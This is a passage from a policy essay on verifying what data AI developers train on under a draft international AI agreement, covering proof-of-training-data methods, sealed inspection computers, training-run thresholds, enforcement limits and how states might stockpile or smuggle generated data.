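Inspectors could let files travel freely and examine what developers train on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, called this problem "proof of training data" and offered a first set of methods:

1. Before training, the developer commits to a random starting point and an order for the data. This makes it harder to invent a convenient history afterwards.
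2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the inspector the data, the code and the saved copies.
4. The inspector tests whether each copy shows traces of the data that supposedly came just before it.
5. The inspector repeats a few stretches of the training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

The test in step 4 relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For each text, the inspector calculates:

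memorisation = average prediction error on unseen texts − prediction error on this text

In experiments with GPT-2 and other small models, this number was on average highest in the first copy saved after the model trained on the text, then slowly fell. The inspector can use this jump to estimate how much of the declared data a developer skipped. Suppose the inspector picks a level that 10% of unseen texts fall below. If 3% of the declared texts also fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, of them. The real share is probably smaller, since training on some texts barely raises the number.

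The tests added as little as 1.3% to the computation used for the original training run, and they caught every attack described in earlier research on such proofs. But Choi and colleagues don't claim that the methods are secure against all attacks, and they expect an inspector to miss changes that affect only a few records.

A smuggled corpus is hard to detect with these methods because the developer trained on it but left it out of the declaration. Checking the declared texts won't reveal it, and although repeating the stretch of training that used it would, because the weights wouldn't match, the inspector can repeat only a few stretches. If the developer used the smuggled data in one of 1,000 stretches and the inspector repeats ten at random, the chance of picking the right one is 1%. The developer could also complete an honest run, pass the inspection and train the finished model on the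 smuggled file the next day. Training on the s1 set took 26 minutes. Inspectors would have to come back and check that the model in use was still the one they had approved.

Even an accurate declaration of what the data contains doesn't establish which model generated it. A developer could declare every smuggled trace and claim that its own model produced them. Inspectors could ask the developer to regenerate a sample with the same model and prompts, which it would struggle to do without a good enough model. They could also look for another company's watermark, or compare the declared texts with fingerprints of all text generated at permitted data centres. Using fingerprints would keep the original conversations private, but it would miss text that had been reworded.

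### Secrecy and the size of the run

Few developers would willingly hand a foreign inspector their training data and weights. Choi and colleagues left that problem for later work, although an earlier paper, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), had sketched an answer. Under Shavit's proposal, the inspector receives only fingerprints of the files. The files go into a group of computers with no outside connection and no permanent storage. These computers check that the files match the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and report the results, which can include general properties of the training data.

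Both sides would have to trust the sealed computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". By July 2025, Baker and colleagues were still listing such trusted clusters among the things that somebody needed to build. They also wanted better tests for data that a developer has designed to fool an inspector who repeats only part of a run. They did find plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, and they expect that states could eventually combine six fairly independent kinds of evidence:

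- security features inside the chips
- devices that copy traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- protected whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The first three need years of engineering, while the other three could start quickly. But the scheme is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and it deliberately exempts smaller ones. At the speed the draft agreement assumes, sixteen chips could train even the largest of DeepSeek's student models on DeepSeek's file in less than a week. Whistleblowers may be the best hope of learning about such a project, but copying the file and training on it might take three people, and Baker and colleagues point out that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are.

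The draft agreement also misses small training runs. A developer doesn't have to report the training data for a run below 10^22 operations. Within that limit, a model with 70 billion weights could be trained on about 24 billion tokens, nearly four times the illustrative corpus. Scher and colleagues chose the figure partly because sixteen H100 chips take about a week to reach it, so hobbyists won't cross it by accident. To include a run like the one on the s1 set, negotiators would have to set the limit about 400 times lower. Inspectors would then be reading the datasets of nearly every university group that works on language models.

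Better training methods would make small runs more useful over time. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has fallen threefold each year. At that pace, in three years a run of 10^22 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^23 today. This is the main reason the draft bans research into more efficient training. That ban would be at least as hard to enforce as a ban on moving files.

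Checks on large training runs still seem the best of the four designs for an agreement aimed at new and stronger models, because a developer who wants to surpass the present leaders will probably need a large run at some point, wherever the data came from. The checks do far less to stop someone from copying an existing skill, and nothing to stop someone from training a small model on pathogen data. To prevent the latter, the agreement would need the narrow licences and tight security around the few existing copies of the data, and it would still depend partly on luck.

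### What states would get for accepting inspection

The draft offers a bargain similar to the one for civilian nuclear power, in which states without nuclear weapons can use nuclear material if they accept inspections. Members may own large clusters under supervision and trade AI chips with one another, but they normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. Scher and colleagues say members could also stop non-members from renting computing power or using models through an API.

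This would be quite a good deal for most countries. They import their chips, many of their people want to use AI, and few of their companies train large models, so they would lose little by opening the occasional large training run to inspectors. They would probably object much more to foreign equipment copying the traffic in data centres that their own ministries and hospitals use, which is another reason to check training runs instead.

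The United States and China can both run strong models without anyone's permission, so access to inference is no reward for them. Each would accept inspection mainly to restrain the other. The draft concedes that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections could expose secrets. To make the terms more acceptable, it allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, with more automated equipment and fewer foreign visitors. But a government that wanted to generate data in secret would choose one of these sites.

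A country with plenty of chips but weaker models gains the most from other countries' data. It might agree to have its large training runs checked in return for guaranteed access to the strongest foreign models. The countries that own those models would hesitate, because a member that can query a strong model heavily can also save the answers to use as training data. They could offer access but limit bulk use and hide full reasoning traces, roughly as cautious companies do with their customers now.

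The draft's enforcement measures would work better for chips than for data. If a member suspects another of cheating, it can ask for a surprise inspection, which both the United States and China must approve. The suspected state then has 24 hours to open the site. Observers may search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but the state could send the illustrative corpus over an office connection in only 34 minutes and delete it in less. A state that withdraws from the agreement must give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters or have them disabled, but it would keep every dataset it had collected, as Khan's customers kept their centrifuge drawings. The draft permits military action against data centres as a last resort, which would destroy the chips but not copies of the data stored elsewhere.

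### Data from before the agreement and from outside it

Governments would have advance notice of an agreement's restrictions. The draft gives them 120 days after it takes effect to declare their large clusters, and negotiations would add months or years to that. In 120 days, the data centre with 10,000 chips could generate over 100 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion in the largest training set among the European Commission's worked examples. A state that expected to lose access to a strong foreign model would have good reason to collect as many of the model's answers as possible first.

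Such a stockpile would also keep its value far longer than generated data does today. The s1 traces soon lost their value because DeepSeek published a better teacher model. But an agreement that stopped new models would also stop better open ones from appearing, and its supporters want it to last for decades if necessary. Throughout that time, traces from the best closed model that existed when the agreement began could remain better than anything an open model can generate.

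Nobody can recall the generated data that developers already hold, but members could at least deposit fingerprints of all their existing training data when the agreement takes effect. If a declared training run five years later included reasoning traces that matched none of those fingerprints, the developer couldn't claim to have held them since before the agreement and would have to explain how it got them. A cheater could deposit fingerprints of its whole stockpile, so the deposits would help mainly against transfers made after the agreement takes effect.

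Even under an agreement, anyone could keep generating data as good as the best open model allows. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and the weights of many were public. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop people from using those weights, so the draft limits only further training. With a reliable checker, a laboratory could also keep a model's best answers, train on them and repeat the process, improving the model a little each time. The draft's definition of training covers this repeated self-improvement, so inspectors could add the rounds together if they found out about them.

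In August 2025, the draft treated the use of existing models as fairly safe because they didn't yet seem able to do much to advance AI research. Models have improved a great deal since then. Scher and colleagues also warn that once a model can cause catastrophic harm just by running, an agreement has to control inference as well as training. Inspectors would then need to be inside the inference data centres anyway, so watching for training data would add less to the cost.

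States that refuse to join are a separate problem because they could train a new model and publish its weights. If that model were better than the members' closed models, controlling data from the closed models would no longer serve a purpose, even if the controls had worked well until then.
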